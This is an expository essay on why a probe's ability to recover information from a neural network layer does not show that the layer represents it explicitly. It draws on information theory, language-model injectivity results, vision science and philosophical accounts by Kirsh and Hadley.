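# Information versus format: why recoverability alone cannot make a representation explicit

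## Information, format and readout in a neural network

Cognitive science, neuroscience and machine-learning research all use the notion of explicit representation. In its usual rough sense, a system represents a fact explicitly when its internal state holds the fact in a form that another part of the system can read with little or no further computation. Information that takes real work to extract is implicit. For example, a passport makes its holder's date of birth explicit. The date also determines the weekday of the birth, but the weekday is implicit because a reader would have to look it up in a calendar.

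Researchers who study brains or artificial networks usually look for representations by decoding. They record the activity of some cells or units, then train a statistical model to predict a property of the stimulus from the recording, such as whether a photograph showed a face or whether the subject of a sentence was plural. If the model succeeds, the activity carries information about the property. It is much less clear what this shows about how the brain or network represents the property, because a powerful enough model may compute the property itself.

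### A layer and its state

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. One common function is the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's *state*, or activation vector, is the list of numbers its units produce for one input to the network.

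For a small example, take pictures of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each 0 for black or 1 for white, and a layer of two units, h₁ and h₂. One unit subtracts the right pixel from the left and rectifies, and the other does the reverse:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

| Picture (x₁, x₂) | State (h₁, h₂) | Do the pixels differ? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
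| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | no |

The layer changes the numbers for only one picture, giving the all-white picture the same state as the all-black one. This change matters a good deal for anything that has to find the edge between a black pixel and a white one.

A state of two numbers is a point on a plane. Real states are longer, and a state of a thousand numbers is likewise a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The same description fits a brain area, with the firing rates of its neurons as the numbers.

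### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its *entropy* is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The quantity −log₂ p(x) is called the surprise of outcome x. It is larger for less probable outcomes, and entropy is its average. A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, so the surprise is 1 bit either way, since log₂ ½ = −1, and the entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

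*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses the fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result. If the witness is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty and so carries 1 bit of information. If the witness answers at random, the report removes none. If the witness is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin fell, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries about 0.53 bits.

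A witness who always names the wrong side also supplies a full bit, since the listener can reverse the report. Mutual information depends only on how reliably two variables go together, so any reversible recoding of the report leaves mutual information unchanged, however long the code takes to undo. In effect, it measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from the report. A *reader* here is whatever takes a state as its input, whether a later part of the same system or a scientist's decoder.

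The two-pixel layer shows how little mutual information can reveal. If the four pictures are equally likely, a picture has 2 bits of entropy, and the answer to whether its pixels differ has 1 bit. The raw pixels and the layer's state both carry that bit in full, so by this measure the layer has done nothing for edge detection. It has also lost information. All-black and all-white pictures produce the same state, so the state's entropy is only 1.5 bits. A layer can lose information but can never add any about the world beyond what its input held, a result called the data-processing inequality.

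### Probes

A *probe*, or decoder, is a model that an experimenter trains to predict some property from a state. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word for small classifiers attached to the layers of image-recognition networks, and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The experimenter runs a network on many inputs with known labels, records the state of one layer for each, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the recorded states. This training does not change the network; Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's training signal from reaching it.

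Their probes were linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the products up, and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no property it answers "yes" when the total is above zero. For several classes it computes one such total per class and converts the totals into probabilities:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the state, W the table of weights, b the constants, and softmax the function that makes the results positive and sum to one. Training adjusts W and b to put as much probability as possible on the correct labels. In geometric terms, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property can only place a flat boundary through the space of states and sort the points by the side they fall on.

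A probe with a hidden layer has nonlinear units of its own between the state and the answer, so it can draw curved or broken boundaries. This lets it read the edge from the raw pixels of the two-pixel pictures, which no linear probe can do. A linear probe would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b both above zero to output "yes" for the two pictures with an edge, and b and w₁ + w₂ + b both at or below zero to output "no" for the others. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four pictures correctly.

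A linear probe can easily detect the edge from the layer's state, because h₁ + h₂ is 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there is not. The edge is therefore *linearly decodable* from the state but not from the pixels. However, the pixels already contain the information, and a probe with a hidden layer gets a perfect score on them too, because its hidden units can learn the same subtractions that the network's layer performs. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the network or the probe did the subtractions.

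Every probe, linear or not, needs testing on cases it has not seen, because a state may contain so many numbers that some combination of them fits the training examples by luck. Alain and Bengio note that the first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million numbers per picture, and that very large models can fit even random labels. Experimenters therefore fit the probe on a training set, use a validation set for decisions such as when to stop training, and report accuracy on a held-out test set.

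Brain scans yield far fewer examples, so neuroscientists usually rotate which part of the data they hold out for testing. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe a typical design. Volunteers in a scanner look at striped patterns of two orientations, and each trial gives one number for every voxel, a small block of tissue. The experimenters train a linear classifier to separate the two orientations using part of the data and test it on the rest, repeating this until each part has served as the test set. If the average accuracy is above chance by a statistically significant margin, they conclude that they can decode orientation from that region.

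Held-out testing guards against memorised examples and chance fits, but not against a probe that has learned to solve the problem itself. A probe that has learned the rule "subtract and rectify" will pass on new pictures as easily as on old ones.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories. The probe's error on validation images was 99% at the input and 31% after the last of sixteen blocks of layers. Part of that fall comes from pooling each channel (one feature computed all over the image) into a single number, which kept the probes small but gave the probe at the input only three numbers and the probe at the end 2,048. The six blocks with 1,024 channels each make a fairer comparison, and across those the error still fell from 77% to 51%. The full state of a later block cannot contain more information about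 the photograph than the full state of an earlier one, so the error fell because the information was rearranged into a form that a weighted sum of the pooled channels could use.

### The same number in three notations

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known illustration of this distinction in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). He writes the number thirty-seven in Arabic numerals (37), binary (100101) and Roman numerals (XXXVII). The Arabic form shows the number as three tens and seven ones, while the binary form shows it as a sum of powers of two, 32 + 4 + 1.

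Different numeral systems make different facts easy to read off. In Arabic numerals, a power of ten is easy to recognize because it is a 1 followed by zeros, but recognizing a power of two takes some arithmetic. In binary, powers of two have that form, so sixty-four, written 1000000, is easy to recognize as one, while recognizing a power of ten takes arithmetic. Roman numerals make both checks awkward and multiplication very hard, which Marr thought was a key reason why Roman culture did not develop mathematics as the later Arabic cultures did. He concluded that any notation brings some information forward only by pushing other information into the background, where it "may be quite hard to recover".

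Anyone who knows the rules can convert each of the three notations into the others without loss, so all three have the same mutual information with the number and with every fact about it. They differ only in *format*, meaning how the information is laid out, which determines what a reader must do to extract it.

Ease also depends on the reader. Alain and Bengio print a picture of a lion beside the image file in hexadecimal code, and remark that only the picture would let a person react in time to survive. The bytes would be more convenient for a program that opens image files. Similarly, Marr's powers of ten are easy to spot only for a reader who can recognise a 1 followed by zeros.

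### Vision as a problem of format

Vision scientists have applied the same distinction to the eye. The neuroscientist David Cox, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, writes that "the problem of vision is not one of information content, but of format". He reasons that the retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, already carry all the information the visual system has to act on, and that later stages of the brain are noisy and can only lose some of it. Yet no later neuron could directly read from the retina's activity that a face is present and use that to guide action.

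DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, explain geometrically why the retina can carry information about who is in view without making it explicit. About a million ganglion cells send signals from the eye to the brain, so each glimpse is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As a person's face turns, approaches or moves into shadow, the point moves over a curved surface. Another person's face has a different surface. The two surfaces do not touch, so the retinal state determines who is in view. But they are folded around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox call such information "badly formatted".

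Late in the visual pathway, the surfaces seem to have become separated. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, despite changes in the object's position and size. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on an equal number of model neurons imitating the primary visual cortex, an early stage, though this result comes from a simulation, not recordings.

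DiCarlo and Cox acknowledge that format is not the only difficulty in vision. When one object hides most of another, or the viewing angle is extreme, two different objects can cast the same image on the retina. The image then lacks the information needed to tell them apart, and the brain can only rely on prior assumptions. DiCarlo and Cox's claim is about everyday recognition, where the retinal image usually contains enough information to identify the object.

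### From decoding to explicit representation

Ritchie and colleagues reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. Many neuroscientists have reasoned as though, or almost as though, a state explicitly represents any property that a probe can predict from it.

The question causes trouble partly because the word "represent" covers several different claims. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four: a state carries information about something, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. Some of these can be true without the others. The retina's activity holds useful information about objects, but in a format that is hard to use. A simple decoder might be able to read the texture of a maze's walls from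 a rat's internal state, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Most researchers use "explicit" to mean that information is in a usable format. A decoding experiment tests for this only if the decoder's abilities are similar to those of the part of the system that would use the information.

Several fields rely on the answer. Vision scientists use linear decoding as part of their evidence that a brain area represents object categories. Since the mid-2010s, researchers on language models have used probes to look for parts of speech, sentence length and much else in a network's layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. The answer also matters to theories of consciousness. Crick and Koch (2003) treated explicit representation as necessary but not sufficient for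 the brain activity that gives rise to a conscious percept. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trained linear probes on every layer of a set of language models to look for the abrupt transitions predicted by one such theory, global workspace theory.

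## Why every layer passes the test of recoverability

The data-processing inequality applies to three variables in a chain. In a network, these are a property Y of the input (say, whether a photograph shows a face), the input X, and the state h of some layer:

Y → X → h

The arrows mean that h depends on Y only through X. A reader who already has the photograph learns nothing more about the face from the layer's state, because the layer computed that state from the photograph and had no other source. The inequality is then

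I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves it from the chain rule for mutual information, which describes a reader who learns two things one after the other. Write I(Y; X | h) for the information that X gives about Y to a reader who already has h. The total after learning both X and h is the same in either order:

I(Y; h) + I(Y; X | h) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; h | X)

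The last term is zero, since a reader who has X can compute h and gains nothing from seeing it. That leaves

I(Y; X) = I(Y; h) + I(Y; X | h)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(Y; h) cannot be larger than I(Y; X).

The term I(Y; X | h) is the information about Y that the layer has lost. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the same split for language models. There, Y is the next token (a word or piece of a word), X is the text so far, and h is the model's internal summary of that text. I(Y; X | h) is then the information about the next token that the full text adds once the summary is known.

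Each later layer takes the previous layer's state as input, so the same proof shows that information about any property cannot increase from one layer to the next.

### An example with parity

Let X be a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight equally likely, and let Y be its parity, even or odd. X has 3 bits of entropy and Y has 1. One possible layer sorts the numbers by parity, sending the even numbers to 0–3 and the odd numbers to 4–7. Another halves the number and rounds down.

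| X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Sorted | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Halved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Sorting is a permutation, which means it gives each of the eight numbers its own new label. A reader with the table can undo it, so the sorted number still carries the full 1 bit about parity. The same is true of the other 40,319 ways of relabelling the numbers, even the haphazard ones.

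Halving merges 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. Every pair contains one even and one odd number, so the halved number carries 0 bits about parity, and no reader can do better than guess. It still carries 2 bits about X, because it shows which pair X came from.

Sorting makes parity easier to read. A linear probe that receives a single number can only pick a cut-off and answer "odd" on one side of it. On the original numbers, the best cut-off gets five of the eight right, because even and odd alternate along the line. On the sorted numbers, a cut-off between 3 and 4 gets all eight right, even though the mutual information between number and parity is 1 bit in both cases.

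### The argument step by step

The case against treating recoverability as explicitness has four steps:

1. The state of a layer is a function of the network's input.
2. So anything that some function can recover from the state, some function can also recover from the input.
3. The input does not explicitly represent everything that some function can recover from it.
4. So the fact that some function can recover a property from a state does not show that the state represents the property explicitly.

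Step 2 does not strictly need information theory. If a decoder can extract a property from the state, anyone can extract it from the input by running the network up to that layer and applying the decoder. The inequality extends this argument to partial information, where the state only improves the odds of a correct guess.

Step 3 alone would be enough for the conclusion, since some properties are recoverable from the input but not explicit in it. The first two steps rule out the objection that raw input is a special case and that recoverability is a good sign of explicitness deeper in the network. Everything recoverable from a deep layer is also recoverable from the input. So if recoverability were enough for explicitness, a face that is explicit in any layer would already be explicit in the pixels, and no layer could make anything explicit.

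Someone could consistently reject step 3 and say that the pixels represent the face explicitly. But "explicit" would then mean only "determined by", and vision scientists would need another word for the difference between the retina and the inferotemporal cortex.

### What mutual information credits to the input

If the input X determines a property Y, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is then zero, so the mutual information I(X; Y) equals H(Y), its largest possible value. By this measure, the input therefore has full information about every property it determines.

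Of the numbers 0 to 7, four (2, 3, 5 and 7) are prime, so whether X is prime is also a 1-bit question, and the written digit carries that whole bit. There are 256 ways to sort the eight numbers into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and each defines a property. Any state that distinguishes all eight numbers carries complete information about all 256 properties, including the many that have no name.

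With eight numbers, a reader could memorise the answers. With a number several hundred digits long, parity is still obvious from the last digit, but checking whether the number is prime takes a long calculation. The digits determine both answers, so both are fully recoverable by the standard of mutual information, which doesn't measure how much calculation each one takes.

Standard formal models of knowledge involve a similar idealisation, in which people know every logical consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, lists it among the problems that look different once we consider computational complexity. He argues that even when we know something is computable, how efficiently it can be computed is not merely a practical matter.

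### Pimentel and colleagues' theorem about BERT

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) brought the inequality into the debate about probing language models. Its main example was BERT, a language model that converts each word in a sentence into a vector, called a contextual embedding, that depends on the whole sentence. In "love is blind", for instance, a reader needs the context to tell that "love" is a noun and not a verb.

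They proposed that probing should mean estimating the mutual information between the embeddings and a linguistic label such as a part of speech. They then proved that BERT's embeddings of a sentence carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Let X be the sentence, h its embeddings and X′ the sentence that a reader reconstructs from the embeddings. Applying the inequality twice gives

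I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; X′)

If the reconstruction is always possible, X′ equals X, so the two ends are equal and the middle term must equal them too. The proof works for any reversible processing and any label, not just for BERT and syntax.

The reconstruction is possible only if different sentences never have the same embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues make the stronger assumption that no two words in any two sentences ever receive the same vector. They call this mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and even vectors drawn at random would coincide with probability zero. They also ignore the limited precision of real computers. The size of the space is suggestive but proves little on its own, since a network could have the same space available and still give every sentence the same vector.

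Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if probing measures mutual information, looking for syntax in a model's embeddings makes no sense, because the answer is known before the experiment starts. They accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract and urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), calls the data processing inequality sound in theory but very unintuitive in practice, since whole branches of machine learning exist to make data more useful by processing it.

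Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite lesson, that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. Suppose every sentence has its own serial number. The serial number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's embedding does, yet the embedding is plainly more useful. Their reading seems better, because a measure that cannot distinguish BERT from a list of serial numbers poorly captures what researchers want to know about BERT, which is a reason to change the measure.

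### Injectivity in language models

A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved injectivity for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. These models keep a separate state for each token, and a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones. The model uses the state at the last position to predict the next token. According to the theorem, different prompts give different last-position states with probability one.

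The proof treats the model as a function of its weights:

1. Take any two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-position states. As the weights vary, this distance varies as a real-analytic function, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, as a curve has no area on a page.
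2. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, the weights can simply pass that token's embedding through. If they first differ earlier, one attention unit can copy the differing token to the last position.
3. So the weights that make these two prompts collide form a set of measure zero, and random initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density (a bell curve, for example) fall in it with probability zero.
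4. Training does not change this. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but except on another set of measure zero it cannot flatten the region. After any finite number of steps, the chance of having landed on a collision is still zero.

The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them together. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extended the analysis to the last-position state at every layer.

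The result requires the model's components to be smooth. Rectifiers are not smooth, and the two-pixel layer, which uses them, gave two pictures the same state. A designer can also force collisions by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings. Von Strauss adds that the argument about training does not cover clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, extended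 each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. These searches cover a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, so they support the theorem but can't replace its proof.

The result holds even for an untrained model with random weights. Its last-position state already determines the whole prompt, and therefore everything the prompt determines, such as the part of speech of each word, the mood of the writer, and whether a number in the text is prime. If recoverability were enough for explicitness, a random network would explicitly represent the grammatical structure of every English prompt it was given.

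### Recovering prompts from states

Injectivity guarantees that the state determines the prompt, but not that anyone can find the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the states at every position of one layer. In a decoder-only model, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SIPIT therefore starts at the first position, runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, and keeps that token. It then repeats this at each later position, with the tokens it has already found in place. The number of trials is at most the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary, and in practice SIPIT uses gradients to guide the search towards likely candidates.

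On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked every time but took over an hour. An earlier gradient-based method, designed to find approximate prompts, recovered none. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a prompt can in principle be recovered from the last position alone, but they leave open how to do this efficiently.

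Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the last-layer states of GPT-2 small. Unlike SIPIT, which checks real tokens throughout, their method first adjusts an artificial embedding, which need not match any real token, until the model's state comes close to the target. It then tests the nearest real tokens and chooses one. Each prompt had ten tokens and counted as recovered only if all ten were right.

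| Method | Text | Prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 600 steps, 100 candidates | Wikipedia | 100 | 10% |
| Up to 600 steps, 100 candidates | Web pages | 100 | 35% |
| Up to 1,000 steps, 2,000 candidates | Web pages | 450 | 66.9% |
| Up to 2,000 steps, 10,000 candidates | Web pages | 200 | 97.5% |
| SIPIT | Web pages | 100 | 100% |

The errors were mostly near misses on very common tokens, such as "the", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens are close together, so a small search error is enough to select a neighbour. Names, digits and technical terms were much easier to recover.

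All the web-page rows used the same model, and its states completely determined the prompts. The success rate still ranged from 35% to 100%, depending on how the search worked and how long it ran, so a reader's success rate is a poor guide to how much information a state contains. Both methods also run the language model many times to read its states, which is nearly the opposite of extracting information with little or no further computation.

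### What a failed recovery can show

The inequality sets an upper limit on the information a layer can carry but no lower limit, so layers can lose information. Failure to recover information from a layer can be evidence that the layer has lost it. Recoverability is necessary for explicitness, though not sufficient, because a state can't represent a property explicitly unless some reader can recover the property from it.

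Barez and colleagues point out that a probe's low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* similarly divides a language model's prediction error into error due to information missing from the internal summary and error due to mistakes by the final part of the model, which reads that summary.

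If two inputs differ in a property but produce exactly the same state, no probe of that state can tell them apart, so this evidence of lost information doesn't depend on which probe is used. Whether the loss matters depends on the property. For example, the two-pixel layer loses the difference between all-black and all-white pictures but loses nothing about edges.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a failed probe never means that the information is missing, provided the model meets the conditions of the injectivity theorem. This follows for exact states, but real computers store states with limited precision.

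### Gains at a single position

Experimenters often probe one position at a time, and the information at a single position can increase from layer to layer. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same transformer design on three tasks: translation, predicting the next word, and filling in masked words, which is how BERT learns. At each layer, they estimated how much information the state at a position carried about the input token at that position.

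This information fell with depth in the translation and next-word models, but in the masked-word model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues note that such a recovery is impossible for a whole layer, and conclude that the extra information came from other positions. Neighbouring positions can hold clues to a word, and attention can bring those clues back to the word's own position.

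The data processing inequality holds for a state when X includes everything that could have influenced it. For one position in BERT, X is the whole sentence, and in a decoder-only model it is all the text up to that position. The embedding of the word at that position is only part of this input, so a later state there can contain information that the embedding lacks. For example, the embedding of "love" doesn't determine whether the word is a noun or a verb, but its state a few layers later may. A probe that does better on the later state can therefore be detecting information that attention has brought in from elsewhere in the sentence.

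Recoverability can show that a network has done useful work by moving information to where a later step needs it, but not that the information is explicit once it arrives.

Voita and colleagues' estimates also depend on a simplification. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the states of 5 million word occurrences into 10,000 clusters and measured the information in the cluster labels. If exact states are unique, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, each one identifies its token, and the dip and recovery appear only at this coarser resolution. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) instead trained decoders to recover each input token from BERT's state at its position. Most tokens remained identifiable at every layer, though the rate declined with depth. A decoder trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12, which suggests that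 the encoding of a token's identity also changes across layers.

### Noise and finite precision

The injectivity theorem treats states as lists of exact real numbers. Computers round these numbers, which can turn two slightly different states into the same one. Von Strauss tested this by rounding the last-position states of several language models. At 8 bits per number, no two prompts in the sample collided, meaning that none had the same rounded state. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the models' weights, not the states.

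Some pairs of prompts produce nearly identical states even at the precision that models normally use. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two last-position states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. In the language model Gemma 7B, the final states for a string of about 50 ones and a string with one more already differed by little more than the smallest difference the computer could represent. Strings of varied digits had to be longer before their states converged, and a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

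The two theorems are compatible. The injectivity result guarantees that the distance between two states is above zero, and Barbero and colleagues' result shows that it can be so small that the computer stores the same numbers for both prompts. Neither a probe nor the rest of the model can then respond to them differently. SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, tolerates noise in a state if the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different candidate tokens would produce at that position.

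Precision also affects attempts to measure information inside a network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers noiseless networks whose units respond strictly more to larger inputs, such as sigmoid units. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, the mutual information between the input and any layer equals the input's entropy, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite, and in both cases it cannot change during training. Earlier studies had reported that it did change, but they had first rounded each unit's output into bins, so their results described the rounded states. The true quantity can vary with what the network learns only if noise is part of how the network runs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes networks trained with such noise in their units.

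Brains are noisy, so a brain area will usually carry less information about a stimulus than the stimulus itself does. The data processing inequality still holds. As Chodrow notes, the proof does not require the representation h to be an exact function of the stimulus X, only that h carries no further information about the property Y once X is known. Random noise unrelated to Y meets that condition. Noise can therefore make a property harder to recover from a brain area than from the stimulus, but never easier, so recovering a property from a noisy system is no better evidence that it is explicit than recovering it from an exact one.

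## What philosophers have meant by explicit representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have mostly proposed one of two requirements for explicitness beyond recoverability. Some require the information to be present in the system as a distinct item, like a word on a page. Others require that the system be able to access the information quickly. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, called these the structural view and the process view. He argued that people's ordinary intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent, and he mainly favored the process view.

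Kirsh begins from the idea that computation makes implicit information explicit. The description "the cube root of 125" is only implicitly about 5, and working it out produces a description that is explicitly about 5. The calculation adds no information, since the first description already determined the answer.

### Present as a distinct item

Printed words are the model for the structural view. Kirsh listed four of their properties. A word has a definite place on the page, it keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence (except for words like "this"), its meaning is determinate, and anyone who knows the language gets that meaning without translating.

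The structural view relies on the first three properties. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) attributes it to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who hold that thinking is computation over symbols. For Fodor, information is explicit when a symbol's syntax (its form and how its parts fit together) encodes it, whether or not the rest of the system can easily access the symbol.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The rival does bring its queen out early, but it never constructs a goal with that content. A program that stored "get the queen out early" as an instruction would behave the same way in this respect, but it would represent the goal explicitly.

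The structural view works less well for "Police police police police police", a sentence from a later discussion by Kirsh. It is grammatical English, and it means that police supervised by other police also supervise police. All five words are visible and each has a definite meaning, so on the structural view the sentence is as explicit as "The kettle is in the cupboard". Yet most readers have to work to understand it.

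Steiner's main objection draws on neuroscience. Neuroscientists have found no neuron or fixed group of neurons devoted to a single content. Brains seem to spread contents over patterns that share many of their neurons, and such patterns are poor candidates for movable, self-contained symbols. A defender of Fodor can reply that a theory of thought describes a level above the neurons. Steiner answers that explicitness is supposed to be a kind of physical presence, so how a brain physically stores information is relevant to it.

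He also points to the connection weights of a neural network. The weights hold general knowledge that shapes every state of the network, but this knowledge does not appear as an item in any of those states. Fodor's slogan "No intentional causation without explicit representation" is hard to reconcile with knowledge that works this way.

### Quickly available

The process view relies on availability, the fourth property of words. Kirsh wrote that explicitness is about "how quickly information can be accessed" and has more to do with processes than with structure.

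The intuitions behind the two views can conflict. In ordinary print they agree, because what is visibly there is also easy for a reader to grasp. The police sentence is visibly there but hard to grasp. Knowledge spread over a network's weights has no separate location, but the network may use it easily. Steiner reports that the philosopher Andy Clark, who defends a process view, counts such knowledge as explicit. Someone who relied on both intuitions would have to call the police sentence both explicit and not explicit, and the same is true of the network's knowledge.

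Kirsh instead proposed a criterion of *constant time*. An operation takes constant time if the number of steps does not grow with the size of its input. A reader who can go straight to the last digit of a decimal number can tell in one look whether it is even, however long the number is. To tell whether it is divisible by three, the reader can add up all the digits, which takes longer for longer numbers. By this criterion, a decimal numeral makes evenness explicit but not divisibility by three. In base-three notation the reverse is true, much as in Marr's comparison of numeral systems.

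As Steiner summarises them, Kirsh's full conditions still include some structural requirements. Symbols must be easy to separate from one another and trivial to identify. A reader must be able to grasp each symbol in constant time and within its attention span, and what a symbol makes explicit depends on the processes it triggers in constant time. Steiner therefore reads Kirsh as still requiring a distinct physical item, but treating this as the less important condition.

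The criterion is too permissive when applied to neural networks. A typical image classifier takes pictures of one fixed size and passes each through the same layers, so it needs the same number of steps for every picture. Taken literally, the constant-time criterion would then count a face as explicit in the raw pixels. The reference to attention span suggests that the constant must be small as well as fixed, but the idea of constant time doesn't determine how small.

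### Explicit for whom

By 2009 Kirsh had turned the criterion into a measure. The less computation a creature must do to extract information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature.

The numeral "5" encodes the number five directly. "The fifth root of 3125" encodes it less explicitly, because a reader has to compute the root. "The 17th root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. But for a creature that has memorised the powers of five up to the 17th and can recall the answer, the 17th root may be nearly as explicit as the fifth root.

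This measure handles the numerals better than the structural view does. A structuralist can say that "5" is a simple symbol for the number while the other two are complex descriptions of it, but has no obvious way to rank one description above the other. The measure also gives a sensible result for the police sentence, which is low in explicitness for most readers and higher for a linguist who has met it many times. Kirsh took the sentence to show that putting something into a natural language is not enough to make it explicit.

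Kirsh's measure is ambiguous between the amount and the speed of computation, which matters for brains and networks. He defines explicitness by the amount of computation, but then suggests that a highly parallel system such as human vision may find complex content explicit because it processes that content rapidly. A person recognises a face in a fraction of a second, yet the visual system performs an enormous number of operations in that time. The retina therefore comes close to making faces explicit for its owner if explicitness depends on speed, but not if it depends on the total amount of computation. Cox's remark that vision is a problem of format makes sense only on the second reading, since it treats the processing that vision does as what separates the retina from an explicit representation of faces.

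### Hadley's objection and an intermediate view

Hadley (1995), in *The “explicit-implicit” distinction*, argued that Kirsh had not shown that people use "explicit" and "implicit" in a seriously confused or inconsistent way. He also rejected Kirsh's constant-time criterion as far too strict, because it excluded virtually every sentence of natural language. To understand a sentence, a reader must at least go through its words, so longer sentences take more time. By this criterion, "The kettle is in the cupboard" would not say explicitly where the kettle is, although it is a clear example of an explicit statement.

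Hadley proposed his own definitions, designed to preserve most people's firm judgements about straightforward cases and to keep a debate of the late 1980s meaningful. In that debate, classicists, who modelled the mind on symbol-manipulating programs, disagreed with connectionists, who modelled it on neural networks, about whether people's beliefs and rules are explicit or implicit. Classical AI stored its knowledge largely in sentence-like form, so if hardly any sentence counts as explicit, the classicists lose the debate by definition.

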